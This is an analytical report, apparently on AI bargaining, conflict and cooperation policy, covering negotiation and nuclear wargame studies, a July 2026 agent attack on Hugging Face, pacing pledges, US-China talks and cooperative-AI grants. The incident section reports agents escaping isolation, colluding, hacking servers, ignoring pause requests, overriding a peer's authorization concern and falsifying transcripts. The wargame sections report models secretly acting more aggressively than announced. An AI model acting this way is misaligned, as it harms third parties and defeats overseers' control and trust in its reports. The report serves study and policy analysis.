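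Players did worse with contracts in ordinary language than with no contract, although these contracts covered about as many squares as the automatic ones. Most contracts covered too few squares for both players to finish, so the players still needed to trade during the game. Those with an ordinary-language contract proposed fewer than half as many further trades. When they rejected a trade, they usually cited the contract, even though it wasn't enough to get them to the goal. A vague agreement between owners could do similar harm if it convinced them that they had already dealt with a problem.

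On half of the boards, one player could finish alone and the other couldn't. On these boards, the automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This may be because in 49% of these contracts, each side agreed to pay for the same number of squares, which can leave the stronger player no better off. Suppose the stronger player would get 70 alone and the weaker player 0, because it needs help with one square. If each pays for one of the other's moves, both get 70. If the weaker player pays for two moves instead, the stronger gets 75 and the weaker 65, so both do better than they would alone.

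An even exchange gives the stronger side no reason to sign, though it may seem fair. An AI company with a clear lead would likewise have no reason to sign if its negotiator traded favours one for one with a weaker rival's. In the contracts that transferred points, the negotiators often agreed to one-sided terms instead. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player received anything for the other's success. When the stronger player made a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it gained a net 7.4 points on average.

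The study is good evidence that current models can use a contract to cooperate more, but the researchers built in enforcement, which is the part owners find hardest. The game always carries out the contract, and no player can become strong enough to stop it. A player who can't make a promised payment scores zero. The researchers also ran every model except GPT-4.1 only once per board, and some models had little need for a contract. LLaMA Maverick reached 97% of the maximum score without one.

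### Language models as national leaders

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 wargame in which Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for two simulated weeks. Every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict when.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. In each turn, both leaders announced an intended action and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their choice didn't have to match their announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

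The table shows how often each model went at least as far as each of four levels:

| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars both resulted from accidents, although it had already chosen an extended nuclear campaign in one and a final nuclear warning in the other.

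No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to back down. If AI negotiators behaved like this in a real dispute, a wide bargaining range would help little, because at least one side has to change its position before they can reach a deal within that range.

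However, every game ended with a winner, and a nuclear strike could decide who won, so a model that treated the simulation as a contest had good reason to strike and little reason to concede. A model that recognised the crisis as an exercise might also have escalated more freely than it would in a real one. The simulation shows that these models didn't refuse to use nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded it, but not that they would turn down a settlement that was better for them than fighting.

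Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. This fits the theory that a side attacks when its opportunity is about to disappear. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario's story. GPT-5.2 also played the other two models only eight times with a deadline and four times without.

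*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested models on single decisions. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models across 151 scenarios. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers.

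The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A leader with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would have a 26% chance of using them at least once in 15 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. A large gap remains, probably partly because Payne's games have an opponent who escalates and require somebody to win.

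The answers in the larger study depended heavily on details that shouldn't matter, and on others that perhaps should:

- **Asking again.** Jensen and colleagues put every prompt to each model five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.
- **The state.** Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, in otherwise identical crises. Some of this may reflect the states' real policies rather than prejudice.
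- **The wording.** Adding that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. It had no significant effect on the other five.
- **The language.** Jensen and colleagues report a result from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

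A leader who consulted such a model once could easily mistake a chance answer for considered advice. Unstable answers would also hurt deterrence and reassurance between states, because a rival that tested the same system could not be sure it would answer the same way in a crisis. Consistency alone doesn't make a model safe, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in crises and also chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

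The 25 arms-control scenarios are more directly relevant to cooperation. GLM-4.7 refused to cooperate in 72% of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69%, while ERNIE 4.5 cooperated in 59%. But the models could answer only yes or no. When a small sample was repeated with "none of the above" as an added option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Much of the apparent refusal may therefore have been a demand for better terms, which bargaining theory predicts a sensible negotiator would make.

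Jensen and colleagues didn't test their scenarios on human experts, so the results can't show whether the models are more aggressive than the people they would advise. Lamparth and colleagues made an earlier comparison in 2024 and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now several generations old, and even the newer studies cover only particular versions, so a later model from the same company might behave quite differently.

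### Partners the agents haven't met

In the race and contract experiments, each model played against a copy of itself. Copies have the same habits and probably the same standard for a fair deal, so these games don't test for the danger Stastny and colleagues describe, in which separately trained negotiators insist on different agreements.

Melting Pot tests this problem with agents that learn by trial and error. The agents know the game but have to play it with some individuals they have never met or practised with (*Melting Pot 2.0*, 2022). A contest built on this test drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. The score was the average reward of the team's own agents, adjusted so that 0 matched the worst of a set of standard agents and 1 the best (*Beyond the high score*, 2025). If the standard agents earned between 20 and 60 in a game, a team whose agents earned 70 would score 1.25.

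A high score means that the agents did well among strangers, but not necessarily that they cooperated with them. The strangers' rewards don't count, so agents that exploited trusting partners could score as well as agents that helped everyone. *Beyond the high score* therefore sorts the contest's games by the cooperative skills they require and estimates each submission's abilities separately.

Most of Payne's crisis games paired two different language models, which often misread each other. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but once nuclear weapons were involved, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to Claude's poor self-control, although Claude's private reasoning shows that it sometimes escalated on purpose. In two games with a deadline, Gemini 3 Flash cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before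 GPT-5.2 attacked.

In all these cases, one model had plenty of accurate information about what the other had done so far but wrongly predicted what it would do next. Torges's concern about different prior beliefs is similar, but here even a long shared history didn't bring the two sides' expectations together. This suggests that peaceful dealings between two companies' systems would be weak evidence of how they would act in a crisis in which one of them was about to lose.

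### People in the roles of states and companies

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, in teams representing the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two political actions of its own invention and decides how to divide its research effort. It can keep either secret. The facilitator decides the results of these choices, and a dice roll often determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

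Cooperation was hard to achieve and usually came about through government action, when an American government formed a partnership with its companies or a Chinese government took control of its own. Companies left to themselves almost always raced once research was public, and many stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. The teams tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

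Agreements between the blocs often came too late. Players who realised near the end that a race was getting out of control had little time to negotiate, and usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. When they did sign an agreement, one side often broke it in secret, for example by continuing research it had promised to stop. In the last minutes, players then turned to cyberattacks or military force. In many races, the losing side attacked to keep the winner from deploying its system, a preventive attack of the kind the theory predicts.

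The best outcomes came when governments recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and signed a treaty with strict verification. The facilitators came to think that a good result often required a guarantee that each state could keep its independence and values. This fits the logic of commitment problems, since a state that expects to survive as the weaker party has less reason to strike while it still can. The guarantee would still have to bind the stronger side.

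These are impressions rather than rates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe frequency in words such as "usually" and "a large minority", and the facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the analysis, as they acknowledge. A late agreement is therefore more likely to fail in the game if the facilitator believes that late agreements fail.

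The players weren't typical leaders either. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked on AI or AI governance or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risks. Such people may know better than a president what a race could lead to, but they have no voters, shareholders or generals to answer to. The game also gives the teams conditions for winning, and its designers wanted to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI. It is most useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, such as a secret project or an election that brings in a government with other priorities, so that negotiators can try to guard against them before they sign.

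## What deployed agents and their owners have done

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The attack led several owners of AI systems to make promises about safety and speed, though it wasn't a conflict between rival systems.

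### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR and the safety research group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

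OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

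The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the others useful information. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. But agents also interfered with each other and ignored requests to pause. When one agent stopped because the attack seemed unauthorised, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

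The attack left everyone involved worse off or no better off, as a conflict can. Hugging Face suffered a breach, OpenAI had to delay training, and the agents gained nothing. But the attack isn't evidence about why bargaining fails, because nobody made a threat, rejected an offer or broke a promise. It shows that many agents together can do damage that none of them could do alone. Because the agents had one owner and a common goal, the incident is closer to collusion and doesn't show how systems trained by rival companies would treat each other.

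The incident also shows how an accidental attack could look deliberate. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its agents until 20 July. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was responsible, OpenAI could have denied it in good faith and been wrong. A mistaken denial like that could be far more dangerous between two hostile states.

Neither report describes a harmful clash with agents that worked for another owner, but this isn't very reassuring because such agents have had few chances to clash. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents are only beginning to interact across organisations. They expect these interactions to bring new failures, because no single organisation will be able to control all the agents involved. Their framework leaves out cases where a human owner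 breaks the agreed rules, which is the danger that matters most for treaties between rivals.

### What outsiders could check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, read reasoning that the company doesn't normally publish, and got more data when they asked for it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

But OpenAI decided which dates and questions Wijk and colleagues could examine. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies, the earlier incidents in training, or the later breach of OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that they tried not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their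 decisions about the text.

The records were not fully reliable. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, and it could take weeks or months. That may be fast enough to learn from an accident, but not to stop a rival that is about to deploy.

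### Pauses and promises to slow down

OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the attack, and stated in August that it would pace its systems' capabilities when its safeguards required it. It paused training again in September, and the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

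These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, so they are better evidence than a statement would be. They didn't depend on rivals doing the same. But OpenAI could end them whenever it chose, and competitors had no way to confirm that all the relevant training had stopped. The public had never seen the model behind most of the July attack, so a company's releases are a poor guide to what it is building.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories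 can't bind the companies, and their request suggests that some tools needed for a verified slowdown are still missing.

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Altman pledged to match it. Admitting evaluators is the only one of the three steps a company can take alone, and it could make later promises easier to check. But the pledge doesn't commit a company to slowing down, and the company can still limit what evaluators see, as OpenAI did in August.

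Public support for pacing is weak evidence that a company will hold back, because a company that intends to race also has good reason to express it. It gains if its rivals slow down and loses almost nothing by saying so. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company is willing to slow down if others do, and a 50% chance that it will race regardless. If 95% of willing companies and 80% of racers would endorse pacing, an endorsement raises the chance that the company is willing from 50% to only 54%.

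We can learn more from a step that sets a company back. If 40% of willing companies would delay a major training run but only 10% of determined racers would, a delay raises the chance that a company is willing from 50% to 80%. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence because the company had just lost control of its agents, and even a determined racer might have paused to fix the problem. If 40% of willing companies and 35% of racers would have paused in that position, the chance rises only to 53%.

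Endorsements could still help. Where Fudenberg and Koh's model allows both racing and pacing, a public promise might tip companies towards pacing, especially if the company making it lets others check that it is kept. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A leading company may therefore support pacing both because it fears an accident and because it wants fewer competitors.

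### The White House Accord

The Trump administration preferred voluntary promises to new rules. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four layers of control.

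On 3 December, US administration officials met the signatories of an AI accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates for them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
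| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| **External auditor** | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| **Board committee** | Oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than a general promise. Outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder for them to judge whether the audit was any good, because the auditor works for the company and reports to its board. The minimum standards are also internal.

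The Accord sets no penalty for missing a date. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open whether turning the commitments into law "over time" might make sense. President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023.

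A signatory's obligations under the Accord don't depend on what the others do. That works for safety measures a company would want anyway, such as stopping its agents from breaking into other firms. A limit on development speed would be much less suited to this approach, since a company that slowed down alone could lose its lead. The Accord sets no such limit, so Gan's model predicts that it could make the race safer without slowing it. The Accord also doesn't cover Chinese developers or American companies that didn't sign.

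The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to discuss the speed of development. But that carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Torges left open how far antitrust law limits cooperation between developers, and American courts may now have to answer part of that question. Until they do, a company's lawyers may prefer that it pause on its own rather than by agreement with a competitor, although an agreed pause would do more to end a race.

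Existing law may give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. A company that publicly promised controls and didn't install them might be accused of deception. Some states have passed binding laws on transparency, incident reporting and, in Illinois, safety audits. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the Accord's principles. Laws like these don't depend on companies trusting their rivals, but a state law can't bind a foreign competitor that stays out of the state's market.

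### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). President Xi visited Washington later that week. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House gave the same timetable (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 later gave the date of the next round as 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

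A channel between the US and Chinese governments could prevent a war that starts by mistake. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack. That could be hard, because a government can't explain an attack until it knows that its own country's agents carried it out, and OpenAI took days to find this out in the July incident. The channel would therefore work best if companies had to report such incidents to their government immediately.

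The details were still unsettled in November. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer the call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The channel was relatively easy to agree on because neither side gives up any capability by opening it, but it does little to slow the race.

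Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose account appears in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The second phrase covers much less than the first. A cyberattack that quietly delays a rival's training run might not count as major, although it is among the most tempting attacks in a race.

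The promise applies to both sides, but neither can easily verify that the other is keeping it, since a government could change its software after an inspection. Human involvement may also add no judgement, for example when an officer approves an AI's recommendation within seconds. If people have time to decide, the promise would reduce the danger of a "flash war" between automated defences, but it wouldn't stop a leader who wanted to attack.

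On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The same day, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules (The Standard, *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*). These positions are consistent if he favours a deal between the two governments but rejects a global one, though it is unclear from his statements which rules he would accept.

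The two governments were trying to manage a crisis while still competing to be stronger in the next one. In the week of the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Taken literally, this makes peace depend on two people staying in power, and neither can bind a successor.

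### How little a quiet period shows

Several months without open conflict between AI owners would be unsurprising even if these promises had no effect. If the risk of a catastrophic conflict is 1% a year, the chance of five months without one is 99.6%. If the risk is 10% a year, the chance is still about 96%. Someone who thought in July that these two levels of risk were equally likely should have raised their probability for the lower one only from 50% to 51% by December.

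Ruling out a 1% annual risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay constant, but AI systems change within months. A period without catastrophe with today's agents is weak evidence about systems that could give one side a decisive advantage, because bargaining theory predicts that the pressure to attack rises when power is about to shift quickly.

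Smaller incidents can provide evidence sooner. If agents from different companies disrupt each other's work, investigators can check whether the cause was a misunderstanding, incompatible demands or a broken promise. If the American and Chinese governments use their new channel during a real incident, they will learn whether each believes the other's explanation. But a small dispute is an easier test than a crisis in which one side expects to lose its independence.

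## What money spent on cooperation has achieved, in AI and outside it

In May 2021, five years before the attack on Hugging Face, a Swiss nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research committed $15 million to a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, to support research on cooperation between AI systems. The donor renamed itself Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

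The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, which had just created the foundation, gave the laboratory another $3 million directly, as the foundation's *Announcements* and Carnegie Mellon University both report.

Macroscopic's $30 million of grants in 2025 went to several causes, including animal welfare and the treatment of AI systems. Its profile on the job site Idealist gives an upper limit of $100 million a year for grants and investments combined. These totals don't show how much goes to preventing conflict.

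### Following the grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation listed twelve grants in December 2024 and five more in July 2025. Converted to dollars, the seventeen grants total about $3.7 million, a quarter of the original commitment. The foundation's total spending is higher, because it had made at least four other grants by then and also pays for fellowships, summer schools and contests. Most of the money went to universities for work on how agents learn, negotiate and form norms.

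Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon develops game theory for AI agents, which, unlike people, can be copied, simulated or inspected. In its 2026 call for research proposals, the foundation cites a 2023 paper by Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld on this point and asks for new commitment tools that build on these properties. Other funders and researchers have therefore used the ideas, but this isn't evidence that a company has built them into a product.

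A grant of $134,175 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paid for the Melting Pot contest, in which agents had to play with unfamiliar agents. The contest drew hundreds of entries and produced data that other researchers have analysed. The foundation ran a second contest, Concordia, in 2024. Researchers at DeepMind had created Melting Pot before the grant, so the grant may have had little to do with any use the company makes of such tests today.

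Akbir Khan of University College London received £10,000 to study opponent shaping, in which agents choose their moves partly to influence what other agents learn. He tested existing methods in new environments and extended them to more complex games. Khan now works at Anthropic, so the grant may have helped put someone who understands cooperation inside a leading AI developer. But he might have taken the same path without the money, and his job there doesn't show that Anthropic uses opponent shaping.

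The grant that most directly addresses conflict between states gave the **Stockholm International Peace Research Institute** 373,000 Swedish kronor (about $39,000) to study how interactions between AI agents could threaten international peace. The institute was to inform diplomats and prepare a possible larger project. Even if the study succeeds completely, governments would still have to decide what to do about the danger and reach agreement with their rivals.

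For any of these grants to reduce conflict, several things have to happen in turn:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| **Researchers produce a method or a test** | Papers, software and two large contests |
| **It works on realistic AI systems** | A few experiments, mostly with older models and small stakes |
| **A developer or government adopts it** | No case in the foundation's grant lists |
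| **It still works in a crisis** | None |
| **Fewer conflicts happen** | Nobody can observe this yet |

There is good evidence for the first step and almost none for the third. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) writes that it is still early to judge the long-term effects of many grants, so the foundation mostly reports its activities. These included £657,000 of new grants in 2024 and 16 doctoral fellowships awarded from 150 applications. Of those who attended its summer school that year, 74% reported more motivation to work in the field. This is an early sign at best, since motivated attendees may never go on to work in it.

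The foundation also took part in consultations on the European Union's code of practice for AI, where it argued for attention to risks from many interacting agents. This is its most direct reported involvement in lawmaking, but taking part does not show that it influenced the rules.

By 2026 the foundation itself wanted a clearer account of how its work leads to results. In its advertisement for a first chief executive, *Chief Executive Officer* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), it sought someone who could set out "a compelling theory of change" and find a wider range of donors. It also said that even its basic understanding of cooperative AI might have to change, because advanced agents were arriving sooner than it had expected. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that the foundation appointed Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK AI Security Institute, to start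 in October 2026. Her experience in government might help with the third step in the table.

### The 2026 call and what it leaves out

The clearest effect of the early money so far is that it helped build a field that other funders now support. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, with support from Google's charitable arm. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists two tiers of grants, one of up to $300,000 and one of up to $1 million.

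The foundation isn't solely responsible for this. The call cites three papers as its inspiration, one from the foundation and the others from Google DeepMind and ARIA, so the latter two had become interested in networks of agents at least partly through their own work.

The partners planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog, whose newest post is dated 9 September, has no announcement of winners, and Schmidt Sciences' page for the call lists no recipients. Until the partners name recipients, the fund has no results to judge, and it isn't certain that they will spend the full amount.

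Some of the research that Schmidt Sciences invites in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* bears directly on conflict. It asks for ways to make believable commitments without an outside enforcer, especially commitments that bind one party only if the other is bound too. It also asks for ways to settle disputes when an agreement between agents breaks down, and for defences against agents that make threats. It gives priority to realistic testing environments, because without them nobody can compare the other methods.

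The exclusions matter more for conflict between owners than for everyday trouble between commercial agents:

- **AI that helps people negotiate or mediate.** This leaves out tools that could help two governments find a settlement within their bargaining range.
- **Work without a technical component.** Designing a windfall clause, a treaty or the rules for an escrow fund would usually fall here.
- **Training that researchers test only on single agents or pairs.** A project that taught two companies' negotiators to get along would have to show an effect on a larger population as well, although two parties are enough for a catastrophic war.
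- **Simple games.** Much of the theory of binding programs uses games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers can apply only if they have a credible plan to extend their results to realistic agents.
- **Unequal access to agents, and concentration of power.** A peaceful carve-up between two owners is therefore out of scope.

These limits are defensible, because a $10 million fund could easily be spread across too many topics, and a clear technical focus makes proposals easier to compare. The funders also explain that some excluded topics can get funding elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation has its own grant area for AI that helps people cooperate, and its *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* lists armed conflict as a suitable subject. One of the foundation's grants gives $213,707 to a Harvard project on negotiations in humanitarian crises, which will test its methods with negotiators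 who work in such crises.

Other donors pay for talks between people. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,167,513 for policy work by the organisation behind these meetings. Such talks can build trust and shared technical knowledge, although scientists can't commit their governments to anything.

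The larger gap is in work on how rivals could share money. None of the seventeen grants pays anyone to draft and test a windfall clause for today's companies, design an escrow that both sides of a dispute would trust, or work out what a losing side would accept instead of sabotage. This work needs lawyers, economists and former negotiators more than computing power, so a few million dollars would pay for a lot of it. A funder who sees conflict between owners as the main danger would do more to fill a gap by funding this work than by adding money to the technical call.

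### Small sums beside very large ones

In 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round at a $965 billion valuation, according to fundsforNGOs' *Anthropic Raises Record $65B Series H at $965B Valuation* (2026). Anthropic said the money would help it meet demand and stay at the frontier of research. If the company spent the $65 billion evenly over one year, the multi-agent fund would cover about 80 minutes of that spending, and the foundation's original $15 million would cover about two hours.

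The comparison shows where the commercial incentives lie. The research could still matter despite its small scale, because a proof or a negotiating method can be copied for free once it exists, while every data centre needs its own chips. One good idea about verification could affect agreements covering hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

The possible benefits are also very large. Suppose a catastrophic conflict would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening. Spending $15 million would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by 0.00015 percentage points. A sceptic can reply that almost any project passes this test if the imagined disaster is big enough, and that no one could ever measure so small a change. The calculation makes it reasonable to fund a promising project, but does not help identify one. It also ignores the chance that a project makes conflict more likely,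 and an equally small increase would cancel the benefit.

Other safety research is a more useful comparison. The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, had more than £27 million ($34 million) after OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That is over three times the size of the multi-agent fund. The Alignment Project supports fields including game theory and economics, so some of its projects may also help with cooperation.

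### Funders, developers and work that might happen anyway

The people who fund this research, those who receive the grants and those who build advanced AI overlap a lot. Of the Cooperative AI Foundation's six trustees in late 2025, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel worked at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Jesse Clifton at Macroscopic. Four of its seven advisers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, at least part-time. Three of the advisers, Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, had led projects that the foundation funded.

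Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with few experts, and they may help research reach the companies that would have to use it. But they make outside evaluation more important, because people who have built careers on a problem find it hard to conclude that it is small or that their grants aren't solving it. Clifton, Dafoe and another trustee, Gillian Hadfield, also wrote some of the main arguments for taking these problems seriously.

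Some funders have also invested in AI companies. The Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, a founder of Schmidt Sciences, both took part in Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million, according to the EA Forum, and the Center joined the second round too. A donor with shares in a leading company makes money if that company beats its rivals, and could lose money if a grant leads to an effective limit on the pace of AI development. Yet profits from those shares can pay for more grants, and an investor may have more influence over a company than a critic does. There is no evidence that these investments changed any particular grant. A funder could reduce doubts about its grants by publishing its holdings and letting people without such financial interests choose projects on pacing and enforcement.

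The foundation asks of every project, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" If a $300,000 project had a 70% chance of going ahead without the grant, the funder is in effect paying $1 million for each additional project.

Companies already have commercial reasons to solve some of the problems in the 2026 call. A business that lets its agent buy from another company's agent needs to know who it is dealing with and whether it will be paid. Other funders have also entered the field. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*, for example, seeks work on preventing collusion and on agents that find deals both sides prefer. Grants probably make a bigger difference where nobody can sell the result. The foundation gave £74,344 to the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how training might make a system spiteful, and 639,830 kronor, about $67,000, to Uppsala University to measure how well AI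 systems can coerce others.

The foundation could test its effect by following applicants it nearly chose. With 150 applications for 16 fellowships, some rejected candidates must have been almost as strong as those who got in. If most of them did similar research anyway, the fellowships added little. If most went into unrelated work, that would be much better evidence that the fellowships made a difference than a survey of people who enjoyed the programme.

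### Money that competitors have already pooled

Rival AI companies have shown that they can share the cost of something they all want. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies, and it has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

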